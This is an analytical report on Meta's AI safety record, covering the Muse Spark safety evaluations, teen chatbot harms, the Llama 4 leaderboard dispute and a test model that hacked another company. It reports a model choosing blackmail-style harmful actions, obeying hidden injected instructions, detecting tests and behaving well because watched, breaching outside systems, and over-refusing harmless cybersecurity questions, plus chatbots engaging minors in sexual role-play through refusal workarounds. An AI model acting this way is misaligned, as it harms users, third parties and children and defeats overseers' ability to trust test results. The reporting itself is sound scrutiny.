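Muse Spark powers Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Unlike Llama, it is closed, and Fortune (2026) described it at launch as primarily an in-house tool. Researchers could not download and test it themselves, so most of what they knew about its dangers came from Meta.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages. Its most serious finding is that, without safeguards, the model probably reached the high level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta worked with Faculty, a British AI company, and outside specialists to write 44 tasks that might otherwise defeat an attacker, such as synthesising a chemical agent. An answer that earned at least half the available points counted as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological ones and 12 of 13 operational ones, such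 as planning an attack. (One passage gives the biological result as 53%, which is impossible with 16 tasks.)

These results are rough. A language model marked the answers, and experts disagreed about which mistakes should fail an answer outright. Meta therefore left that part of the marking scheme out of the results, which may make Muse Spark look more dangerous than it is. But Muse Spark had no internet access or other tools, which could have improved its answers. An open-weight model that Meta does not name did about as well, so similar help was already free to download.

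Meta deserves some credit for rating its own model high-risk, but the rating had little consequence for the company, because version 2 of its framework still allowed it to launch the model with safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken extra precautions with some of their models in 2025 because they could not rule out similar biological risks.

The table shows some of the other results, along with results for Muse Spark 1.1, an update that Meta released in July. The rivals in April were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

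| Test | Better score | Muse Spark, April | Rivals, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: refuses dangerous biology questions | Higher | 98.0% | 59.2–95.4% | 97.7% |
| MASK: stays honest under pressure | Higher | 89.1% | 44.1–90.3% | 95.7% |
| AgentHarm: carries out harmful tasks | Lower | 26.0% | 8.2–21.6% | 3.4%, on a different set of tasks |
| Agentic Misalignment: takes harmful actions of its own | Lower | 47.7% | 0–51.4% | 1.1% |
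| AgentDojo: obeys hidden instructions | Lower | 11.7% | 0.2–3.0% | 0.7% |

BioTIER consists of 501 prompts from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on subjects such as regulated pathogens and research that could make a disease more dangerous. Meta's 98.0% is impressive, but the comparison with rivals favors Meta. Meta tested its finished chatbot with all its filters, while it tested rivals' models through the interfaces they sell to developers, which may lack the filters in the rivals' chatbots. Meta discloses this in a footnote.

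Meta AI also refused more than 90% of the BioTIER prompts with each of five standard tricks, such as putting the question in a poem. The tricks were fixed, whereas a determined attacker would try something else after each refusal. Meta said it might later add attacks that adapt in this way to its biological tests.

Refusing too much is also a problem. In its default mode, Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, another figure that a company concerned only with its image could have left out.

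AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to tools will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Muse Spark complied 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta described the result as a baseline for the future, because people could not yet connect the chatbot to the outside tools that most of these attacks need. This is a fair point about the danger in April, but the model itself was still more likely to carry out harmful tasks than two of its main rivals.

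Agentic Misalignment measures how often a model takes harmful actions, such as blackmail, without being asked to. Testers put the model in charge of work at an invented company, where it may learn, for example, that someone plans to replace it. Claude and GPT-5.4 never took harmful actions, while Muse Spark did in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% limit in the framework Meta published the day before the launch.

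Meta presumably had the score, or a similar one, when it published that limit. There is no evidence that it chose the limit to suit the score. But a limit that allows harmful behaviour in nearly half of all cases offers little protection. Of the four models compared, it would have ruled out only Gemini.

Meta also reported a poor result on privacy, where its record is worst. In a test of whether a model reveals personal details in the wrong setting, Muse Spark scored 78.3% on a worst-case measure of violations, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. Claude did slightly worse than Muse Spark.

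Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers heavily edited his research on the company's users, but these results include a lot of material that is embarrassing to Meta. This counts against the critics' prediction, at least for catastrophic risk. It isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't see which tests Meta ran and left out.

### A model that knows when it is being tested

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a near-launch version of Muse Spark. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it.

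Good test results are less reassuring if the model behaves well because it has detected the test, since it could still be dangerous when it isn't being tested.

Meta investigated and found signs that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. The possibility of being in a test came up in 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public tests but only 2.0% of those from Meta's internal tests, perhaps because its training data included material from the public ones. Meta concluded that the problem was no reason to delay the launch.

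That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Meta's percentages count only the cases where the model said it suspected a test, and a model could notice a test without saying so. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Apollo's finding is also directly relevant to loss of control, one of the dangers Meta's framework is meant to prevent.

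Meta included Apollo's finding in both its launch announcement and the long report. By contrast, the public learned about much of the company's unwelcome research into Instagram from a leak or a lawsuit.

### Was the report on time?

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April. Both of Meta's 8 April announcements refer to the report as if it were already available. Meta may have edited the announcements later or replaced an earlier version of the report, so the dates alone do not prove that it launched the model without a report.

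In the framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but sets no deadline. If the report came out on 28 April, people had been using the model for 20 days before anyone outside Meta could examine the evidence that it was safe. The wait was longer for Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. Meta announced on 8 April that the mode would roll out gradually, but its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, eight weeks later. Meta reran only some of the tests for that report, and the model's honesty score on MASK had fallen from 89.1% to 82.5%.

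California's SB 53 is stricter than Meta's own promise. It requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When Meta explains that it applied its framework to Muse Spark because of the model's abilities, it does not mention how much computing power it used, so it is unclear whether the law covered the launch.

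The delay had ended by July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day Fortune (2026) reported the model's release.

### What changed by July

Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than the version from three months earlier. Its success rate on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, was 92.9%, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out a high risk rating for cybersecurity before safeguards, in addition to the one for chemistry and biology. It was also opening the model to outside developers, who could connect it to tools, so weaknesses that Meta had treated in April as a future problem now affected its product.

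Most of them had shrunk. The new model followed hidden instructions far less often, and the rate of harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. The drop in AgentHarm, from 26.0% to 3.4%, is harder to interpret because Meta switched to a verified subset of the tasks and judged the answers by its own content rules. It did not publish the older model's score on this new version of the test.

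The improvement in Agentic Misalignment may have come from Meta training the model to behave better, as it should have done after April, or from the model becoming better at recognising a well-known public test. Its score on a separate test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Both explanations could be true, and testing the model on scenarios it had never seen would help to distinguish them.

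Meta compared the new model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By then, according to Fortune, its rivals' leading models were GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Meta's claim to match its peers' best safety results applies to slightly older models.

### Which claims have outsiders checked?

Outside testers, including Apollo, produced several of these results. The security company Gray Swan found the April model easier to hijack than the others it tested. An outside team also found a handful of ways around the model's safeguards, most of which Meta says it fixed before launch. Meta published these unflattering findings, which makes it less likely that it chose the friendliest testers.

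Not every outside test is fully independent. Meta describes the FORTRESS test as third-party, but it came from Scale AI, which Meta partly owns. Muse Spark did worse on FORTRESS in April than GPT-5.4 and Claude, so there is no sign that the connection helped Meta's model.

Other claims can be checked. SecureBio provides BioTIER on request, so a researcher could put its questions to Meta AI and count the refusals. The dangerous abilities behind the high rating are much harder to check, because Meta used secret tasks and an unreleased version of the model trained without refusals. Meta has good reason to withhold both, since releasing either would help attackers. Government testers could examine them in private, but by June Meta had not joined the voluntary US testing programme.

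Outsiders can only partly inspect Meta's safeguards. They can test whether Meta AI refuses a request for dangerous information, but not whether Meta spots users who keep asking, because Meta withholds details of how it does so. The cyber safeguards deserve particular attention because, by August 2026, Meta's models were among those that had hacked other companies.

Meta published far less about consumer AI harm. It tested Meta AI against its content rules, which cover child safety, but chose not to give numerical results in the April report. Readers therefore can't tell how often the chatbot breaks those rules in conversations with children, although they can find out how often it refuses questions about pathogens.

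## Did Meta's chatbots repeat the pattern?

Because Meta published no child-safety scores, most of the evidence about its chatbots and teenagers comes from reporters, an advocacy group and court documents. The people who gathered it were looking for failures, so the failures may seem more common than they were, but there is much less reason to doubt that they happened.

Meta's chatbots are an easy test for critics who say its social media record predicts how it will handle AI. The chatbots appear in Instagram's direct messages next to a teenager's real friends, Meta gains when conversations run longer, and its global head of safety weighed in on the chatbots too. Meta should also find chatbots easier to control than users' posts, because it writes the rules for what the chatbots say. If Meta's record on Instagram can't predict how it treats teenagers who talk to its chatbots, it can hardly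 predict how carefully Meta will test its AI for biological weapons risks.

### Did the chatbots reach teenagers before the safeguards were ready?

Meta unveiled its first chatbot characters in September 2023, on the day Markey asked it to wait, and allowed people aged 13 and over to use them. The month before, contestants at Defcon, a hacker conference, had tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but also more boring. People familiar with the episode told the Journal that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, and that Meta then loosened its rules. One change exempted romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content.

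After hearing about staff concerns, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI, the company's main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even if the tester first gave an age and school grade. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

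Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the testers' use of the chatbots was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Test conversations can't show how many real teenagers had such exchanges, so the exchanges may have been rare. But a Meta employee wrote in an internal note that the company's own testers could get inappropriate content "within a few prompts" after saying they were 13. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's suggestion that people would have to spend hours manipulating the product.

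Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested a wider range of dangers. Its testers used accounts with teenagers' ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. The group's assessment, *Meta AI*, reports that the chatbot sometimes gave no safety response or crisis resources even when a tester explicitly disclosed self-harm, though at other times it did offer crisis resources. In one series of chats, Meta AI stored a tester's weight-loss goals and kept bringing them up, but didn't remember that she loved her sister and liked history class. The group rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk and advised that nobody under 18 use it.

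The assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so readers can't use it to compare Meta AI with a rival or measure later progress. Its complaints also vary widely in seriousness. One is that Meta AI recommended a particular brand of deodorant. Still, responding to a teenager who discloses self-harm is one of the most basic requirements for a chatbot open to 13-year-olds, and missing even a small share of such messages would be serious.

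Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two years after launching the first ones, according to tportal's *Meta uvodi tinejdžerima još jedno ograničenje vezano uz umjetnu inteligenciju*. The controls would let parents follow the topics of conversation, block particular characters or turn the chats off. In January 2026 Meta said it would halt teenagers' access to the characters "until the updated experience is ready", as The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports. That wording strongly suggests the earlier version wasn't ready for teenagers.

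The evidence supports the first prediction, though not quite in the way critics expected. The Journal reported that Meta had fairly strict safeguards in 2023 and then weakened them, whereas critics had expected it to launch before its safeguards were finished. Inexperience is therefore a poor excuse. Other companies' chatbots have failed teenagers too, but the Journal reported that Meta was unique among its top peers in letting its characters offer a full range of social interaction, including romance.

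### Did managers override their staff's warnings?

The most detailed evidence about who made these decisions is a set of internal emails and messages that New Mexico obtained for its child-safety lawsuit and that became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj English TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries a fuller copy of the story, but its headline wrongly attributes the state's claim to the court. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited.

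Meta released the companion chatbots in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in a message that he didn't consider it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbots that posed as minors and offer them to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. In February, an employee reported that Zuckerberg also opposed such chatbots and wanted to stop explicit conversations, at least with younger teenagers.

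But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing "Mark's decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual companionship.

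New Mexico alleged that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the messages it cited showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

Stone is right about what the February message says. Yet more than a year later, the Journal found that adults could still have romantic conversations with characters that described themselves as high-school students. The Journal had given Meta transcripts from one sexualized schoolgirl character in February 2025, and the character was still available two months later. If Zuckerberg did give the order, Meta failed to carry it out, which would be a failure of the company's enforcement more than of his judgement.

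His reported rejection of parental controls is harder to explain that way. The message about it is third-hand, and a manager might claim the chief executive's support to end an argument. But the Journal's sources also said that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a plan to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. A Meta spokesman denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. The message and the Journal's report support each other somewhat, although the Journal and the state may have relied on some of the same employees or documents.

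Zuckerberg eventually accepted one restriction. Late in 2024, after a long staff campaign that enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from chatbots that other users had created. Staff warnings therefore had some effect even before the Journal began its tests.

The episode also complicates the claim that advertising explains Meta's conduct. According to the Journal, Meta's initial caution suited its "all-ages, advertiser-friendly business model", but Zuckerberg seems to have worried more about missing the next big product. According to employees, he said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." If they quoted him accurately, his own judgement and competition seem to have mattered more than advertising.

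In Judge Biedscheid's August ruling, the First Judicial District Court also found that harmful engagement "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". It cited testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and teenagers can misuse the chatbots. The finding supports the first prediction but doesn't show who approved the chatbots or which warnings they had heard. Meta plans to appeal and said it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online", according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay $727m in New Mexico*.

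Meta's written rules for chatbots point to a different kind of failure. The Reuters investigation of August 2025, reproduced in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document with more than 200 pages of instructions for the staff and contractors who build and train the chatbots. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children and allowed a chatbot to describe a child as attractive. They did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, a limit quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

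Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Stone said that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The document gave examples of both acceptable and unacceptable answers, which suggests that somebody had thought about which answers to allow, although mistakes do get into long documents.

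According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. So in this case managers may not have needed to override anybody, because the people who should have objected had signed off.

Evidence from the years up to September 2025 partly supports the second prediction. Staff warned about specific dangers, and Meta rejected or delayed several of the safeguards they wanted but accepted others. It is unknown whether the prediction holds for Meta's later conduct, which only newer evidence can test. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes a possible counterexample. If Meta held the product back because of the test results, its managers heeded a warning.

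### Did the fixes wait for exposure?

Meta made several changes to protect teenagers from its chatbots in 2025 and 2026, and each followed some outside pressure.

| When Meta acted | Outside pressure | What Meta changed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | The Wall Street Journal shared its test results | A version of Meta AI for teenagers' accounts that refused to go beyond kissing in role-play |
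| August 2025 | Reuters asked about the leaked rules | Removal of the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children |
| October 2025 | Senators and federal regulators were asking questions | Parental controls for AI characters, and limits for teenagers modelled on PG-13 films |
| January 2026 | Trials in Los Angeles and Santa Fe were about to start | A pause in teenagers' access to AI characters |
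| April 2026 | Meta had lost the first phase of the New Mexico case in March | A way for parents to see what their teenagers discuss with Meta AI |

Meta made the first change after seeing the Journal's findings but before the article came out, although Fortune (2025) presented it as a response to the article. On 29 April 2025 senators wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had put profit before children's safety "despite repeated warnings" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). A group of state attorneys general also wrote on 27 May, pointing out that nearly a billion people a month were using Meta AI (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

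Despite this attention, the rules allowing romantic conversations with children were still in place when Reuters asked about them in August. Meta had changed what the chatbots said to teenagers after the Journal exposed their conversations, but it changed the written rules only when a reporter had a copy. It left in other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the updated document. After the Reuters report, Senator Hawley opened an investigation, and in September the FTC ordered Meta and several other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

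The Common Sense Media tests suggest that the first round of fixes worked only in part. After the fixes, Meta AI was much better at filtering sexual content for teenagers' accounts, but it didn't always block explicit role-play and failed to respond properly when a tester described a teacher grooming a student. Its failures over self-harm were more basic. Because the Journal's article had been about sexual content, this difference is what we would expect if Meta mainly fixed the problems that reporters had found. Without failure rates, though, we can't tell how much better the safeguards for sexual content were than those for self-harm.

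Meta gives a different reason for its later changes, saying that parents had asked for more insight into their teenagers' conversations with AI characters and more control over them. It also applied the January pause to people who claim to be adults but whom its age-prediction software identifies as likely teenagers, which is stricter than trusting the birthday on an account. But Meta announced the pause on Friday, 23 January, and the internal messages about Zuckerberg became public the following Monday. Meta already knew what was in those messages because it had handed them over during the lawsuit. Meta also wasn't leading the industry, since Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chats the previous autumn.

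In April 2026 Meta also announced a council of experts on AI and well-being to help develop its products for young people. Magyar Nemzet's *A szülők leselkedhetnek, miről beszélget gyermekük a chatbottal Facebookon, Messengerben, Instagramon* (2026) called the new parental access unsurprising given the timing of the lawsuits. In *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, makes the same complaint about Meta's platforms generally, saying that the company introduced safeguards because of public pressure, not concern for children. Meta's lawyer told a court that week that the company takes these issues seriously and tries to act on them.

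The evidence partly supports the third prediction. The best evidence against it is the restriction Zuckerberg approved in late 2024, because staff had persuaded him before the chatbots became a public scandal. Meta made all three changes since September 2025 while it was under investigation or in court, but that was true of the whole period.

These changes also don't show that the remaining chatbot is safe. Teenagers could still use Meta AI when Meta paused the characters, and Common Sense Media had found that chatbot unreliable on self-harm. A new test that used teenagers' accounts and reported failure rates for self-harm as well as sexual content would show whether Meta has fixed the problems that received less press coverage.

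## Did Meta's handling of its most capable models repeat it?

Meta's most capable models are a harder test of its critics' argument than the chatbots were, because the greatest danger comes from what people might do with the models or what the models might do on their own. The critics' four remaining predictions are that Meta will release such models quickly and irreversibly, overstate their safety, resist binding rules and cut its safety teams.

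### Releases that Meta cannot take back

Meta intended the first Llama only for approved researchers, and when it leaked, the company could only ask websites to take copies down. The leak was a security failure, so on its own it is weak evidence of what Meta was willing to release.

Meta's next decision, to release the weights of Llama 2 rather than keep the model on its own servers, is better evidence. It did the same with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no way to enforce the ban on a model that anyone could download.

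Meta's precautions improved for a while. Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it had volunteers attempt simulated cyberattacks and plan fictional chemical and biological attacks, some with the model's help and some without. The model gave them no significant advantage. Blumenthal and Hawley had found this kind of risk assessment missing in 2023. When Meta released Llama 4 nine months later, it reported in the model card (a short document describing a model) that it had tested for the same dangers, but gave no scores for chemical and biological risks.

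Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to a Llama model, and a US Commerce Department review concluded in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. The releases may have been reasonable for models of that ability, but they still fit the prediction, which was about speed and irreversibility, not how much damage would follow.

### Why did Meta keep Muse Spark closed?

In April 2026 Meta chose not to release the weights of Muse Spark, its new flagship model. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. Any prediction that Meta would always release the weights of its best model was therefore wrong, although it did release those of the smaller Muse Glimmer in August.

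Meta had good commercial reasons to change course. Fortune reports that it had spent billions of dollars on Superintelligence Labs. Competitors can also copy or build on an open model. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, he described an auction in which people could pay for more computing power than the free version of its AI provides. A company that plans to sell access has less reason to give the weights away.

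Meta also had a safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the model as probably high-risk without its safeguards, and someone who downloads a model can remove many of them. Caution and profit both favoured a closed release, so Muse Spark can't show which mattered more to Meta. A better test would be a dangerous model that Meta could profit from releasing openly, for instance by undercutting a rival's paid product.

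The prediction of fast, irreversible releases therefore held from 2023 to 2025 but not for Muse Spark.

### The delayed agent

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, can send a user's emails, book travel and make payments. Meta delayed the launch for months to work on safety, a decision Zuckerberg has defended as "clearly the right thing for people and for us" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta is supposed to keep separate from its own systems and from other users.

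Some later evidence supports Zuckerberg's account. About four months before the launch, a researcher found a flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens on machines Meta's staff were using to test Muse. Meta shut down the affected service, fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $300,000, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Meta's reward programme has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings. Meta publicly described this flaw and four others on 2 November, but didn't say how many test machines had been exposed.

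Inside Meta, the last weeks before the launch were more hurried. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes an internal post in which executives attributed an urgent security push to a "sudden spike" in reported ways to escape the virtual machines. An anonymous employee told Koebler that at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases, and complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch". Koebler notes that companies often do urgent security work before a major launch. But this push began on 27 August and lasted several weeks, so some of the work probably continued after customers started using Muse.

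At the launch, Meta (2026) advertised "first-of-its-kind privacy, safety, and security protections" in these same virtual machines. Within weeks, an outside researcher reported another flaw, which could have given an attacker access to a user's machine and the emails and files on it. Meta then added a clearer warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The product may have had new protections despite this serious flaw, but a customer who read only the launch announcement would have thought it safer than it was.

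Meta may well have postponed Muse by months and then been unwilling to postpone it again when new problems appeared in late August. The delay is still some evidence against the charge that Meta always launches first, but it is weaker evidence than Zuckerberg's account suggests.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Meta's most embarrassing claim about a frontier model was the score it advertised when it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The score put Maverick, one of the new models, second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version of Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version people could download, and mentioned this only in small print. When LMArena later ranked the public version, it came 32nd.

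LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. If a developer tests 27 variants and publishes only the best score, that score will usually overstate the model's ability, because one variant is likely to score high by chance.

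In January 2026, after leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in the people involved. LeCun has criticised Meta's new AI leadership, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits the rankings.

The dispute was about how well Llama 4 chats, not how safe it is, so strictly speaking it falls outside the critics' prediction. It is still relevant because using the same method in a safety test, by testing a carefully tuned model and releasing a different one, would make the test nearly worthless. Zuckerberg has since replaced the leaders of Meta's AI work, which is a reason to give Llama 4 less weight when judging the Muse models.

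### A test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for it, for a configuration error that gave the model internet access. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the technology news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

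Irregular's account matches Meta's. Its spokesperson said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Irregular later confirmed that breaches at OpenAI and Google were part of the same problem, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Since one supplier's error affected four developers, the incident provides almost no evidence that Meta is more careless than its rivals.

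The incident does raise a question about supervision. The tests took place in May, but Irregular didn't tell the developers until late July, so Meta apparently didn't know for about two months that its model had attacked a real company.

Meta confirmed the incident within about two weeks of learning of it, much sooner than Google did, but The Information reported it first. Meta promised to "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts", but three months later it doesn't appear to have published one. Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed 141,006 test runs and described its three incidents separately, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

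Irregular refused to tell Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, whether the error had affected other clients. Its own review of 14 August gave no total for attacks on real systems. Meta may still publish its retrospective, but until it does, outsiders can't judge how well Meta supervises these tests or what it has changed.

The evidence is mixed for the prediction that Meta's safety claims would be rosier than independent measurements. The Muse launch supports it, and the missing retrospective is a further, mild reason to doubt Meta's claims. But Meta made its most detailed claims about catastrophic risk in its 2026 reports on Muse Spark, which included many results that made the model look bad.

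### Which rules has Meta resisted?

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta wouldn't sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta was the only leading American developer to refuse the whole code.

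The code is voluntary, so Meta didn't break the law by refusing to sign it. Dozens of large European companies had also asked the EU to delay its AI rules, and Kaplan may have been right about parts of the code. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and it has published the training data summary the Act requires for Muse Spark. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary about 72% for transparency but only 48% for usefulness.

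To fight state AI laws in the United States, Meta has created four political action committees, which raise money and spend it on elections. It plans to spend $65 million in 2026, partly to support politicians who would allow new data centres, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, citing the *New York Times*. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) This is little money for Meta, but it can have a large effect on state elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a larger committee with similar aims, so the spending does little to distinguish Meta. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

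Meta doesn't oppose every rule. After California adopted SB 53 in 2025, a Meta spokesman called the law a positive step. Zuckerberg's August essay also proposed that frontier developers let the government examine their models during training, which would give officials more time to find dangers than a test just before launch.

But Zuckerberg meant for this proposal not to slow anything down. Business Today reports that he has argued that "any policy that slows American model releases", even by a month, could let foreign developers race ahead. That position would rule out most laws that could delay a dangerous model. The prediction that Meta would resist binding rules is well supported, though several of its rivals have resisted some of the same rules.

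According to Pardesi and Dey, the Trump administration told developers in August that its planned voluntary safety tests wouldn't cover open-weight models such as Llama. Open-weight models would then receive less government testing than closed ones, even though developers can't withdraw them after release.

### Should developers slow down together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown and that outside evaluators get extensive access to frontier systems. Zuckerberg replied that each developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely can, according to the Associated Press.

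He agreed with part of Amodei's plan. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice", said Superintelligence Labs already used them in several areas, and wanted a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. Alexandr Wang added that outside evaluators should be part of a developer's governance during training and deployment. Neither seems to have promised the extensive access that Amodei described, whereas Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt a similar approach.

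Much of the disagreement depends on whether one developer can slow down alone without losing the market. If it can, a pact to slow down together is unnecessary and might help the leading companies keep newcomers out. If it can't, developers will be tempted to neglect safety unless everyone slows down. Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable, which suggests that a developer could lose a lot by slowing down alone.

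The two sides also fear different things. Zuckerberg argues in the August essay that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. He wants powerful AI to be widely available for the same reason. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) points out that he published the essay days after Meta confirmed that its model had hacked a company. Platformer objects that he treats safety as a question of who holds power, when developers struggle to control their models even in tests.

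The lawyer analogy works best when everyone's AI does what its owner wants. If a model has a hidden fault that makes it disobey, everyone who gets the model gets the fault too. Zuckerberg could answer that a slowdown run by a few companies has its own dangers, and plenty of people with no stake in Meta would agree. His opposition to a coordinated slowdown is a position in a real dispute rather than misconduct, so it doesn't count against Meta here.

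Zuckerberg also said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, not to racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That commitment is a more useful test of Meta's conduct than his opinion of Amodei's plan, but outsiders can't currently check it because they don't know how Meta divides its computing power or what it counts as racing. Even a minority share could support a very large research effort.

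### Cuts and hires

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four years after creating it. Most of the staff moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Facebook had done much the same with its civic integrity team. Safety staff inside a product group can influence decisions earlier, but they work for managers whose main job is to launch the product.

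OpenAI dissolved two of its own safety teams in 2024, so the break-up doesn't distinguish Meta much from its rivals. Critics made the prediction in September 2025, and only later events are a fair test of it.

Meta made the cuts to its risk organisation the following month, when it also cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs, though those weren't mainly safety jobs. In June 2026 Superintelligence Labs hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, who had founded the AI security startup Virtue AI, and other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

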